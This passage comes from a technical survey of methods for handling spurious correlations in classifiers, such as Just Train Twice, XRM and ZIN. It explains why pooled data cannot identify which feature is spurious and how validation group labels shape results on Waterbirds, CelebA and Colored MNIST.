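The method first trains a network in the standard way on most of the training data, for example 90%, and freezes everything except its last layer. It then repeatedly retrains the last layer on the held-out remainder, adjusting the weight of each held-out example $i$ by its *influence*,

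$$-\nabla R_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

Here $\nabla\ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, $\nabla R_g$ is the gradient of the loss on group $g$ of the target set, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss. The result estimates how the loss on group $g$ would change if example $i$ counted slightly more. If it is negative, the example helps the group, and the example's weight goes up. Groups with high loss count more in the total.

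The loss on the target set distinguishes a gull in a forest from a wren mislabelled "waterbird". Extra weight on the gull moves the last layer towards recognising waterbirds on land, which lowers the loss on that group in the target set. Extra weight on the wren makes the model more likely to call landbirds waterbirds, which would raise the loss on the target set's landbirds.

Qiao and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the class labels in the held-out data and left the target and validation sets clean. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly, and almost all the mislabelled minority examples received weights close to zero. This is a severe test because, if the held-out data were a tenth of Waterbirds, flipping 40% of the labels would mislabel about 140 landbirds on land as waterbirds and leave only three or four waterbirds on land correctly labelled.

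The rest of the network was trained on data without the added noise, though, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the representation itself is learned from noisy labels. The information that separates the two kinds of example comes from people, who have to label the class and background of every image in the target set correctly. Qiao and colleagues conclude that a limited annotation budget should go towards the quality of that set.

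## Why the same data can support opposite answers about which feature is spurious

The training data don't always contain the information needed to tell a minority example from a mislabelled one, so people have to supply it. Lin and colleagues show this with an example small enough to check by hand.

### Two stories behind one table

Each input has two features, and the features and the label all take the value 0 or 1. The first feature equals the label 75% of the time and the second equals it 85% of the time. Two-class Colored MNIST has this form, with the shape of the digit as the first feature and the colour as the second. Lin and colleagues describe two ways in which such data could arise, each with two equally large environments:

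- In the *digit story*, the digit comes first, and the label agrees with it 75% of the time. The colour then copies the label, correctly 80% of the time in environment A and 90% in environment B. The digit is the core feature, and this is how Colored MNIST was in fact built.
- In the *colour story*, the colour comes first, and the label agrees with it 85% of the time. The digit then copies the label, correctly 80% of the time in environment A and 70% in environment B. The colour is the core feature.

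The next table gives the share of images in which both features, one of them or neither agrees with the label.

| Agrees with the label | Digit story, A | Digit story, B | Colour story, A | Colour story, B | Pooled, either story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 67.5% | 68% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Digit only | 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20% | 22.5% | 17% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
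| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

Someone who can see the environments can distinguish the two stories, because the digit's reliability stays at 75% across environments in the digit story, and the colour's stays at 85% in the colour story. Once the environments are pooled, the four shares are the same in both stories.

Neither more pooled data nor a better algorithm can settle which feature is spurious. Suppose an algorithm trained on the pooled data relies on the digit with probability $p$. The data has the same distribution in both stories, so $p$ is the same in both. The algorithm therefore relies on the core feature with probability $p$ in the digit story and at most $1-p$ in the colour story, so raising $p$ to do better in the first lowers the best it can do in the second.

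### The error set in each story

Lin and colleagues don't apply an error-set method to these numbers, but the result follows directly. A reference model that combines the two features as well as possible follows the colour whenever they conflict, because colour matches the label more often. Its error set $E$ is therefore the 15% of images in which colour and label disagree.

Repeating $E$ by a factor of $0.85/0.15\approx5.7$ makes the colour predict the label correctly in exactly half of the reweighted data. The digit is right in 75% of the images both inside and outside $E$, so its accuracy stays at 75%. The second model therefore uses the digit instead of the colour. The same happens in both stories, but $E$ means something different in each.

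Consider a dataset where digits from 5 to 9 and the colour red both indicate class 1, and one image is a green 7 with the label 1. If the digit determines the class, the label is right and the colour is misleading, so this is the kind of image the second model should learn from. If the colour determines the class, green means class 0, so the label is wrong and the digit matches it only by chance.

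| | Digit story | Colour story |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of $E$ | every minority image, three quarters of them correctly labelled | only wrongly labelled images |
| Enrichment of the minority | 6.7 | 1 |
| Wrong labels after repeating $E$ | 25% | 50% |
| Test accuracy of a colour-only model | 10% | 85% |
| Test accuracy of a digit-only model | 75% | 10% |

The last two rows assume test data in which the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. In the colour story, the reference model already uses the core feature, so premise 1 fails, and all its errors come from wrong labels, so premise 3 fails too. The method replaces this model with one that uses the spurious feature.

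Environment inference has the same problem. In both stories, splitting the data by the reference model's errors makes the colour look unstable and the digit look stable, so an invariant learner discards the colour.

Prediction entropy doesn't settle the matter either. It can separate a mislabelled landbird from a waterbird on land because the wrong label contradicts both the bird and the background. Here the spurious feature copies the recorded label, including its mistakes, so a wrong label usually contradicts only the core feature. A model that uses both features is least certain about the images in which they conflict. One set of these images has correct labels and misleading spurious features, and the other has mostly wrong labels. Which set is which depends on which story is true.

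A spurious feature could also follow the recorded label in real data. For instance, if a hospital treats patients according to the recorded diagnosis, a tube or dressing visible in later scans would match that diagnosis even when the diagnosis was wrong.

### The mirror image of Colored MNIST

Lin and colleagues also built a dataset, MCOLOR, for the case where the label depends on the colour and the digit is the spurious feature. Its images look like those of Colored MNIST. In each dataset's test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label 10% of the time. The table below gives accuracies in per cent, and its first row is for a network that sees only the core feature.

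| Method | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Standard training | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| Learning from Failure | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| IRM with known environments | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

Judging by training accuracy, the methods without environment labels behaved similarly on both datasets. Standard training reached 86.4% and 86.3%, and Learning from Failure reached 76.7% and 76.6%. IRM, the only general method in the table that was given environment labels, was also the only one whose training accuracy changed substantially, from 71.4% to 84.9%.

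EIIL relied on the digit both times. That gave it the best test accuracy of the general methods on Colored MNIST and the worst, by a wide margin, on MCOLOR. Learning from Failure mostly kept relying on the colour, so its results run the other way. Averaged over the two test sets, EIIL scored 42.5%, standard training 47.3% and Learning from Failure 47.7%. A pure digit classifier would average 42.5% and a pure colour classifier 47.5%. (Guessing would average 50%, because the test data penalise the wrong feature so heavily.)

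Creager and colleagues had already produced a related failure by lowering the label noise until the reference model learned the digit. That experiment changed the training data but kept the digit as the core feature. In MCOLOR, the training distribution stays the same while the spurious feature changes, so even knowing exactly what the reference model learned would not determine which feature is spurious.

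### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to a broad class of data. It assumes that each input combines core and spurious features without losing information about either, and that the label depends only on the core features and independent noise. "Core" means a direct cause of the label, which in both datasets matches what the task's designers intended. The spurious features must have some relation to the label, and the learner sees only inputs and labels pooled over the environments.

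Under these assumptions, some other choice of core and spurious features generates exactly the same pooled distribution, and some of what was spurious is now core.

The proof swaps the roles of the features. In the simplest case, with one core feature $X_v$ and spurious features $X_s$, the same joint distribution factors in a second way:

$$P(X_v,X_s,Y)=P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)$$

Read from left to right, this is a recipe for generating the data. For Colored MNIST, it draws a colour at random, then a label based on that colour, agreeing with it 85% of the time, and then a digit that agrees with the label 75% of the time. If there are several core features, the proof exchanges only one of them.

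Any joint distribution factors in this way, so the theorem is very general, but it shows only that an alternative explanation exists, not that it is believable. Nor does it rule out a method that succeeds on every dataset people care about. Lin and colleagues conclude that such methods must rely on an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for certain answers, and ask researchers to state it openly. For Just Train Twice, Learning from Failure and EIIL, they identify this bias as the assumption that the first model relies heavily or entirely on the spurious feature.

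### Time, place and other auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, adds information of a kind that often comes with the data, such as the time or place at which someone took a photograph. Let $Z$ be this auxiliary variable. ZIN learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the examples into a small number $K$ of environments, and trains the representation $\Phi$ and a shared classifier $\omega$ with the objective

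$$\min_{\omega,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\{\omega_k\}}\ R(\omega,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(\omega_k,\Phi)\big]$$

$R$ is the average loss and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is environment $k$'s part of it. The bracket measures how much a separate classifier $\omega_k$ for that environment would improve on the shared one. In the digit example, if $Z$ reveals the environments, separate classifiers lower the average cross-entropy of a colour-based model by about 0.010, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. For a digit-based model the improvement is zero. The colour-based model's loss is 0.14 lower to begin with, so even in this comparison the digit-based model has the lower penalised loss only if $\lambda$ is larger than about 14.

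Unlike EIIL, ZIN doesn't let the split depend directly on the label. If it could, the algorithm could separate the images whose digit matches the label from those whose digit doesn't, and the core feature would look unstable too. Lin and colleagues prove that $Z$ must meet two conditions, which are sufficient under some further assumptions and also necessary:

1. Once the core features are known, no split based on $Z$ gives further information about the label.
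2. For every spurious feature, some split based on $Z$ changes how the feature relates to the label.

In an illustrative simulation, each example has a location with two coordinates, and the core feature agrees with the label 80% of the time. The spurious feature agrees with the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other. The halves differ only in the second coordinate.

| Information available for the split | Condition that fails | Worst test accuracy |
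|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | none | 77.25% |
| Second coordinate | none | 77.21% |
| First coordinate | 2 | 16.84% |
| The inputs themselves | 1 | 25.99% |
| Inputs and labels | 1 | 58.85% |

Extra information $Z$ isn't enough on its own, because someone has to know roughly how $Z$ relates to the label. Lin and colleagues advise against using any $Z$ that directly causes the label or results from it.

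This is hard to judge on real data. For recognising smiling in CelebA, where gender correlates with smiling, worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with standard training and 50.5% with EIIL. ZIN reached 47.6% with one other facial annotation as $Z$, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones. Smiling raises the cheeks, so this annotation may well be a result of the label, which the advice rules out, but accuracy still went up.

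Another task is to classify land cover from satellite data, with all test locations in Africa. ZIN scored 66.1% with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate variables, which Lin and colleagues say contain some information about the label. EIIL scored 64.8%, well above the 58.3% from standard training. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's reference model had learned the spurious features, as intended. EIIL's bias can therefore be right on real data, but we can't tell when from the training data alone.

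In *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) object that auxiliary information is often unavailable or expensive for graphs such as molecules, and that nobody can verify the conditions on $Z$ without further assumptions.

Complete environment labels may not be enough either. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a separation parameter $\gamma$ that measures how differently the environments shift the spurious features. If $\gamma$ is zero, the core features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. In Colored MNIST, $\gamma$ would be zero if the colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in both environments. When $\gamma$ is positive, the critical sample size in one regime is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving the separation quadruples it. A few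 very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the core feature is identifiable but no efficient algorithm can find it, if a certain sparse recovery problem is as hard as they assume. An exhaustive search would succeed but take exponential time. These are worst cases, and they don't show that any of the usual benchmarks is hard in this sense.

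### A yes or no from a person

Nam and colleagues can reply that they never claimed to work from data alone. Their method asks a person for a yes or no about the dataset's bias, and when there are two candidate features, that answer supplies the information the theorem shows is missing from the data. Someone who answers "yes" for Colored MNIST and "no" for MCOLOR would sensibly run Learning from Failure on the first dataset and standard training on the second.

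If a person decides whether the easily learned feature is spurious, that decision defines the spurious feature, and the reference model's errors only locate examples where the feature misleads. To decide, the person needs some idea of what the feature is, but these methods are most attractive when nobody has noticed it. When there are several features, some may be spurious and others not. For instance, the person may judge the background spurious but not the shape of a bird's bill.

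A person could instead look at the error set before using it. Nam and colleagues suggest something similar when discussing the method's wider effects: examples that are hard for a model to learn could help people discover biases that nobody has studied. If most of the errors were waterbirds in forests, the problem would be easy to recognise. This requires more than one bit of supervision, but it lets the person see the errors before judging which feature is spurious.

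### Do real tasks favour one story?

Another reply is that the colour example is contrived. People who label bird photographs look at the bird, and a task where the label depended on something else in the photograph would be odd.

Waterbirds supports this reply. If the task had really been to classify the background, and the annotators had mislabeled 5% of the images, the bird's species would have to match every recorded label, including the wrong ones, although species has nothing to do with the background. The theorem allows this, but few people would believe it. When one feature matches the label perfectly and another has exceptions, it's reasonable to suspect the one with exceptions.

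That argument assumes that the core feature nearly always determines the label. It does not apply to two-class Colored MNIST, where neither feature matches the label perfectly and the spurious one is more reliable. Online comments and medical diagnoses probably fall somewhere in between, since competent annotators disagree about them. Finding out which feature has no exceptions also requires a person or a fully trained network, rather than a reference model whose training stops early.

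Chen and colleagues try to formalize this intuition. They first prove their own impossibility result for graphs, showing that two sets of environments with different core subgraphs can produce the same pooled data. They then assume *variation consistency*, meaning that the relationship between the strengths of the core and spurious correlations stays consistent across environments. They give the example of a molecule, where the data collection process is unlikely to reverse the roles of a functional group, such as OH, and the larger scaffold it is attached to.

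Chen and colleagues claim that this assumption resolves the counterexample of Lin and colleagues, but it permits both stories. Colour is the stronger feature in both environments, whether in the digit story (80% and 90%, against 75%) or the colour story (85%, against 80% and 70%). The assumption does exclude a different case, in which the spurious feature is stronger than the core feature in one environment and weaker in the other.

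GALA also splits the data by whether an auxiliary model is correct, then looks for the subgraph that examples of the same class share across the split. Its guarantee assumes that, within a class, the spurious subgraphs on the two sides have nothing in common. In the colour example, this assumption would fail because the split would follow the core feature, and the spurious digit would agree with the label equally often on both sides.

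GALA did well in experiments on synthetic graphs with three classes. The table gives test accuracy for four combinations of core and spurious correlation strengths.

| Method | Core 0.8, spurious 0.6 | Core 0.8, spurious 0.7 | Core 0.8, spurious 0.9 | Core 0.7, spurious 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.3% | 75.7% | 51.4% | 42.7% |
| EIIL | 77.0% | 74.3% | 51.5% | 39.7% |
| GALA | 84.3% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 72.5% |

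GALA works whether the core or the spurious feature is stronger, which is a real improvement over EIIL here. But no two columns are mirror images, so they don't test the theorem. A test would need, say, one dataset with core 0.8 and spurious 0.9 and another with core 0.9 and spurious 0.8. The pooled data would be the same in both, but the core feature would be different. By Chen and colleagues' own impossibility result, any method without further information must fail on one of the two. For molecules, that information is a chemist's knowledge of functional groups and scaffolds, which may be sound but doesn't come from the reference model.

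### A heuristic rather than a definition

One can also use the procedure without accepting its definition of a spurious feature. The error set is then a low-compute way to search for examples that might deserve more weight, and the search needs to work often enough to be worth running.

The Waterbirds results in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* are good evidence for this. Most of the images its signal flagged belong to the majority groups, yet rebalancing with the flagged images still helped the worst group. The signal flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, although the first group is more than three times as large. It flagged only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups.

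If this reply is right, a heuristic can't settle which features count as spurious. If a second model stops using some feature after training on the flagged images, that isn't evidence that the feature was spurious, since the same thing happens to the colour in MCOLOR. Success on Waterbirds is evidence about datasets like Waterbirds, so somebody has to estimate how often new datasets resemble it. The benchmarks are a poor sample for that estimate because they were picked for their harmful biases.

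### Easy cues that are legitimate

In many tasks an easy cue is a proper reason for the answer, although the colour example may be unusual for birds. Suppose a grower wants to sort photographs of tomatoes into ripe and unripe. Colour gives the right answer for 85% of them, and the exceptions are mostly varieties that stay green when ripe. The tray pattern happens to match the label 75% of the time, because the grower used up one batch of trays early in the season.

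The reference model learns colour, and its error set contains the ripe green tomatoes. Their labels are correct, so this isn't label noise. Colour isn't a spurious feature either, because the grower would be happy for the classifier to use it. But repeating the error set 5.7 times stops colour from predicting ripeness in the training data. If the photographs show other signs of ripeness, such as skin texture, the second model may learn them and do better on the green varieties. It will probably do worse on ordinary tomatoes, where colour predicted ripeness well. If those signs are hard to see, the tray is the best remaining predictor.

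Sanh and colleagues probably saw a mild version of this on SQuAD, where the main model seems to have lost useful information along with the shortcuts.

How easily a network learns a cue doesn't show whether the cue is a harmful shortcut, because that depends on the task. Red and green are as easy to tell apart on a tomato as on a handwritten 7, but colour is relevant only to picking the tomato. Recognising this takes the grower's knowledge of the task, which a method that sees only photographs and labels doesn't have.

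## What the group-labelled validation set supplies

In most published experiments, people supply such knowledge through the *validation set*, data held back from training and used to choose a method's settings. Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a group-labelled validation set to choose the reference model's training time $T$, the weight $\lambda$, the learning rate, the penalty on large weights, and when to stop training the second model. They tuned Learning from Failure, CVaR DRO and standard training in the same way.

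### Tuning for average accuracy instead

To measure how much the validation group labels help, Liu and colleagues repeated the search with average validation accuracy as the target, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
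|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Without the labels, all three methods did worse than standard training, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. (Standard training did have the labels for its own tuning, so the comparison favours it.)

Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty on large weights and longer training, both of which shrink the error set $E$. Tuning for worst-group accuracy had the opposite effect. On Waterbirds, it gave Just Train Twice a penalty 10,000 times as strong as the one it gave standard training, and a learning rate 100 times smaller. Someone looking only at average accuracy would have no reason to choose these settings, since they lower it by four points.

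The search space also reflected prior knowledge. For Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues searched over $T$ = 40, 50 and 60, the range in which the method works. A search between 1 and 300 passes would have relied more on the labels.

Later comparisons often treat validation group labels as part of the standard set-up. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. The results table in *SAGE* (2026) is more explicit about the labels, with separate CelebA entries for Just Train Twice with and without them.

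### How few labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also shrank the validation set and tuned Just Train Twice again.

| Share of validation set used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The paper's caption attributes the drop at one twentieth to CelebA, but the figures show it on Waterbirds. The text supports the figures, since it describes 119 Waterbirds images (a tenth of that set) and 993 CelebA images (a twentieth) as enough. Nguyen and colleagues also reprint the 76.0% under Waterbirds.

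A twentieth of the Waterbirds validation set is about 60 images. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training data, about seven of the 60 are waterbirds on land. Misclassifying one more of them lowers that group's accuracy by about 14 points, so one can hardly tell a good setting from a mediocre one. The CelebA sample probably contains about nine blond men, yet accuracy held up, perhaps because the search on that dataset included few bad settings.

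The model gets very little information from the labels in this way. With three training times, three pairs of learning rate and penalty and, say, three values of $\lambda$, the search has 27 combinations, each with up to 300 stopping points. Picking one of these 8,100 options takes about 13 yes-or-no answers. On Waterbirds, using the labels to make this choice raises worst-group accuracy by 24 points.

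### What the labels decide

The validation groups also determine which feature the final model drops, because the pooled training data don't identify the spurious one. Suppose that someone runs Just Train Twice on Colored MNIST and on its mirror image MCOLOR, which have the same training distribution, using a group-labelled validation set for each. On Colored MNIST, the groups combine the label with the colour, and the worst group does best when $\lambda$ is large enough to make colour useless. On MCOLOR, the groups combine the label with the digit, and tuning should select $\lambda=1$, which is standard training and produces a model that relies on colour.

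The spurious feature is therefore whichever attribute a person chose to define the validation groups. Each setting of the reference model produces a candidate error set, and tuning keeps the one that helps on those groups. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners must know about the spurious correlations and define groups accordingly. They leave open how well the method works when the groups are wrongly specified or missing.

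Tuning selects settings by how well the second model does, without checking whether the reference model's errors match the attribute. On CivilComments, it selected an error set that was nearly the whole toxic class and had little to do with identities. The labels therefore give some guarantee about the final model's accuracy on the chosen groups, but they don't show that the reference model found the chosen feature. If no setting gives a reference model with useful errors, the labels can only help select the least bad setting.

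### Spending the labels on training

Someone who has group labels might do better to train on them. Nguyen and colleagues use them to retrain the last layer with group DRO, and they need only average accuracy to choose the underlying network. With the same fractions of the validation set, their method did much better than Just Train Twice. The table also includes *Spread Spurious Attribute*, which trains a network to predict the group of each unlabelled example from a few labelled ones.

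| Validation labels used | Just Train Twice | Spread Spurious Attribute | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 20% | 84.0% | 88.9% | 90.4% |
| Waterbirds, 5% | 76.0% | 87.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA, 20% | 81.1% | 88.9% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, 5% | 82.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% |

Retraining the last layer with 60 labelled pictures of birds beat Just Train Twice with all 1,199. The standard network apparently already represents the bird well enough that a few labelled examples can make the last layer use that representation.

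The labelled examples have to be new to the network. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the last layer on the same images that had trained the rest, worst-group accuracy was only 75.2% on Waterbirds and 69.2% on CelebA. The network has memorised those images, so their loss is low and their gradients carry little information. When they instead set aside 30% of the training data with group labels, worst-group accuracy was 89.6% and 90.6%, compared with 86.0% and 88.3% for group DRO with group labels for all the training data. On CivilComments, the method's accuracy was lower than group DRO's (68.6% against 70.5%). These runs still used the labelled validation set to choose the final model.

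In *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) consider every assignment of groups to the unlabelled examples that roughly preserves the known group sizes, and train the model against the assignment with the highest group DRO loss, instead of inferring a single set of labels. If the true assignment is among those considered, this loss is at least as high as the true group DRO loss, so reducing it also limits the true loss. One motive is privacy, since inferring a person's gender or race could expose something the person chose to withhold.

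Their guarantee is weak for rare groups. If group sizes may deviate by $\epsilon$, the true assignment meets this limit with probability at least $1-2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}$ for $N$ examples. For the 4,795 Waterbirds images and $\epsilon=0.02$, this probability is about 96%, but the tolerance of two percentage points is larger than the 1.2% share of waterbirds on land. The worst-case assignment also tends to put high-loss examples into whichever group has the most weight relative to its size. High loss is therefore still a proxy for membership of a neglected group, as in Just Train Twice, although here people have named the groups and roughly fixed their sizes.

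### XRM: two networks that copy each other's mistakes

In *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2024), Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues object that tuning on human group labels defeats the purpose of inferring them. Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), is meant to replace the labels at every stage, including the choice of settings.

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and assign one to each of two networks, the *twins*. Each twin trains only on its own half.
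2. At each step, ask each twin to predict the labels of the half it doesn't train on. If it confidently predicts a class other than the recorded label, replace that label, with high probability, by the prediction. The other twin then trains on the new label.
3. Repeat the training with several combinations of settings and keep the twins that end with the most changed labels.
4. Put an example in the "mistake" environment if either twin gets its original label wrong, and in the other environment if both get it right.
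5. Combine environment and label into groups, and train a new model on them with group DRO.

With $C$ classes and a predicted probability $p$, the chance of replacing a label is $(p-\frac1C)\cdot\frac{C}{C-1}$. For two classes this is $2p-1$, so a label is never replaced when $p$ is 0.5 and is replaced 80% of the time when $p$ is 0.9. The chance is low when $p$ is near $1/C$, which protects the labels early on, when the twins' mistakes are random.

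For example, the half of the data that trains twin B may include a picture of a waterbird on land. Twin A, which was not trained on that picture, might predict "landbird" from the trees with probability 0.9. The label then probably changes to "landbird", which removes one of the exceptions that would have trained B to use the bird instead of the background. B then relies more on backgrounds and makes more confident mistakes on A's half, which in turn changes A's labels. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber.

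The twins need this push because an ordinary network classifies too many minority images correctly, which is also why the reference model in Learning from Failure needed one. Pezeshki and colleagues found that performance suffered when they removed either the label changes or the held-out halves. The twins' loss also weights both classes equally, which should reduce the rare-class errors that filled the error sets of Just Train Twice.

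Neither twin has trained on the validation images, so step 4 assigns environments to them too. These inferred groups replace human labels for choosing the final model's settings and stopping time.

### Results with inferred validation groups

The table gives worst-group accuracy for group DRO, averaged over ten runs. In the first column, the groups are the classes. The final test always uses the human-labelled groups.

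| Dataset | Classes only | Human groups | XRM groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 67.3% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 68.4% | 88.3% | 89.1% |
| MultiNLI | 68.6% | 73.4% | 72.1% |
| CivilComments | 66.6% | 73.8% | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST (two-class) | 9.9% | 10.1% | 69.7% |

Over the first four datasets, XRM averages 80.4% and the human groups 80.5%. On Colored MNIST, the human environments are the halves where colour matches the label 80% and 90% of the time, so group DRO on them learns colour and fails. XRM's twins separated the images with misleading colours from the rest.

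In Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison without validation group labels, bias amplification (BAM) averages 79.8%, against 58.9% for Just Train Twice, which they describe as the best rival to XRM. BAM gives each training example an adjustable variable to absorb the quickly learned pattern, and it beats XRM on Waterbirds (89.1%) and CivilComments (79.3%). Learning from Failure scores 75.0% on Waterbirds in the same table, but only 44.1% in Liu and colleagues' results, where it was tuned for average accuracy. The two papers probably used different rules for choosing settings. For instance, choosing by accuracy on the worst *class* needs no group labels and would already reject some bad settings.

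The inferred environments don't have to resemble the ones people would draw. In PACS, a dataset of artworks, cartoons, sketches and photographs, XRM put every training picture of a dog into the same environment, whatever its style. Training with XRM's environments still gave 77.3% accuracy on the hardest style, compared with 77.7% for environments drawn by people, 72.6% for standard training and 71.6% for a random split.

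### Where "easy means spurious" remains

XRM does not need human group labels for each new dataset, but its design still determines which feature counts as spurious, as those labels did. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST. Within each pair of rows below, the pooled training data have the same distribution and only the core feature differs. The accuracies are on test data where the spurious feature is usually misleading.

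| Digit agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Core feature | Standard training | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | digit | 37% | 71% |
| 75% | 85% | colour | 85% | 57% |
| 85% | 75% | digit | 67% | 82% |
| 85% | 75% | colour | 75% | 40% |

XRM helps when the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious one and hurts when it is easier. The last two rows suggest that the twins rely on the feature that is easier to learn, even if it is less predictive, because the final model dropped colour even though the digit predicted the label better. Pezeshki and colleagues accept this limit, cite the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues, and recommend XRM for problems where the user wants the model to ignore the fastest-learned feature. A person still has to decide whether to ignore that feature, which is Nam and colleagues' yes-or-no question.

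The method relies on this assumption at more than one step. Changing labels towards the twins' early, confident mistakes amplifies whatever they learn first. On images, the twins are just a final layer on a frozen pretrained network, so "easy" means easy to read off that network's features. Wrong labels also produce early, confident mistakes, and a method called CrossSplit uses a similar pair of networks to correct such labels.

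Choosing the twins with the most changed labels also assumes that the spurious feature contradicts the labels more often than the core feature does. This is true on Waterbirds, where the background contradicts the label on 5% of the images and the bird never does. It is false on two-class Colored MNIST, where twins that used only colour would change 15% of the labels and twins that used only the digit would change 25%. The rule would therefore prefer the digit twins, and the final model would learn colour. XRM still reached about 70%, presumably because none of the candidate twins learned the digits.

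The main evidence for this rule is a plot for Waterbirds, in which settings that changed a larger share of labels tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on the human-labelled groups. Human labels therefore helped to justify the rule on a benchmark, and users of XRM apply it to datasets where nobody can check it. Pezeshki and colleagues also discard settings for which the twins misclassify every example of one class. This would have ruled out the constant reference model that Creager and colleagues selected when tuning on CivilComments.

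### A later proxy for worst-group accuracy

Garg and colleagues have a different way to choose models without group labels. Their *neural classification tree* trains for one to three passes, then splits each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified examples and a "hard" branch of errors. It trains a separate output for each branch and may split again. To score a model, they group the validation examples by the branch the model predicts and take the lowest accuracy among the branches. They use this *pseudo worst-group accuracy* to decide when to stop training, how deep to grow the tree, and which settings to choose from a search of 50 to 100 trials.

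The next table compares the methods' worst-group accuracies. The figures come from Liu and colleagues, Pezeshki and colleagues, and Garg and colleagues, whose set-ups differ, so gaps of a few points mean little. GEORGE selects models by accuracy on its worst cluster, and ExMap clusters maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction.

| Method | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
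|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, tuned for average | no | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| GEORGE | no | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Neural classification tree | no | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| ExMap | no | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| XRM with group DRO | no | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Just Train Twice | yes | 86.7% | 81.1% |

Several label-free methods now match or beat Just Train Twice even when it has its labels. *SAGE* lists another, DISC, at 88.7% on Waterbirds. On these benchmarks, at least, the 24-point penalty for losing the labels applies only to the older methods.

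Garg and colleagues checked the proxy by comparing how it and true worst-group accuracy ranked checkpoints during training. The rank correlation (1 means complete agreement) was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on a five-class Colored MNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on skin lesions. The proxy is less reliable for estimating worst-group accuracy than for ranking checkpoints. On CelebA, it averaged 70% on validation data for two-level trees whose true worst-group accuracy on test data was 86%. The comparison covered checkpoints within a training run, but the search had to rank different settings.

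The correlation was only 0.43 on the version of MNIST with few eights. Standard training already does well there, so the first passes classify many eights correctly and send them to the easy branch. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the tree fails to isolate the minority when its features are easy to learn. The proxy would then measure accuracy on the wrong groups, and without human labels nobody could tell from a high score whether the method had worked.
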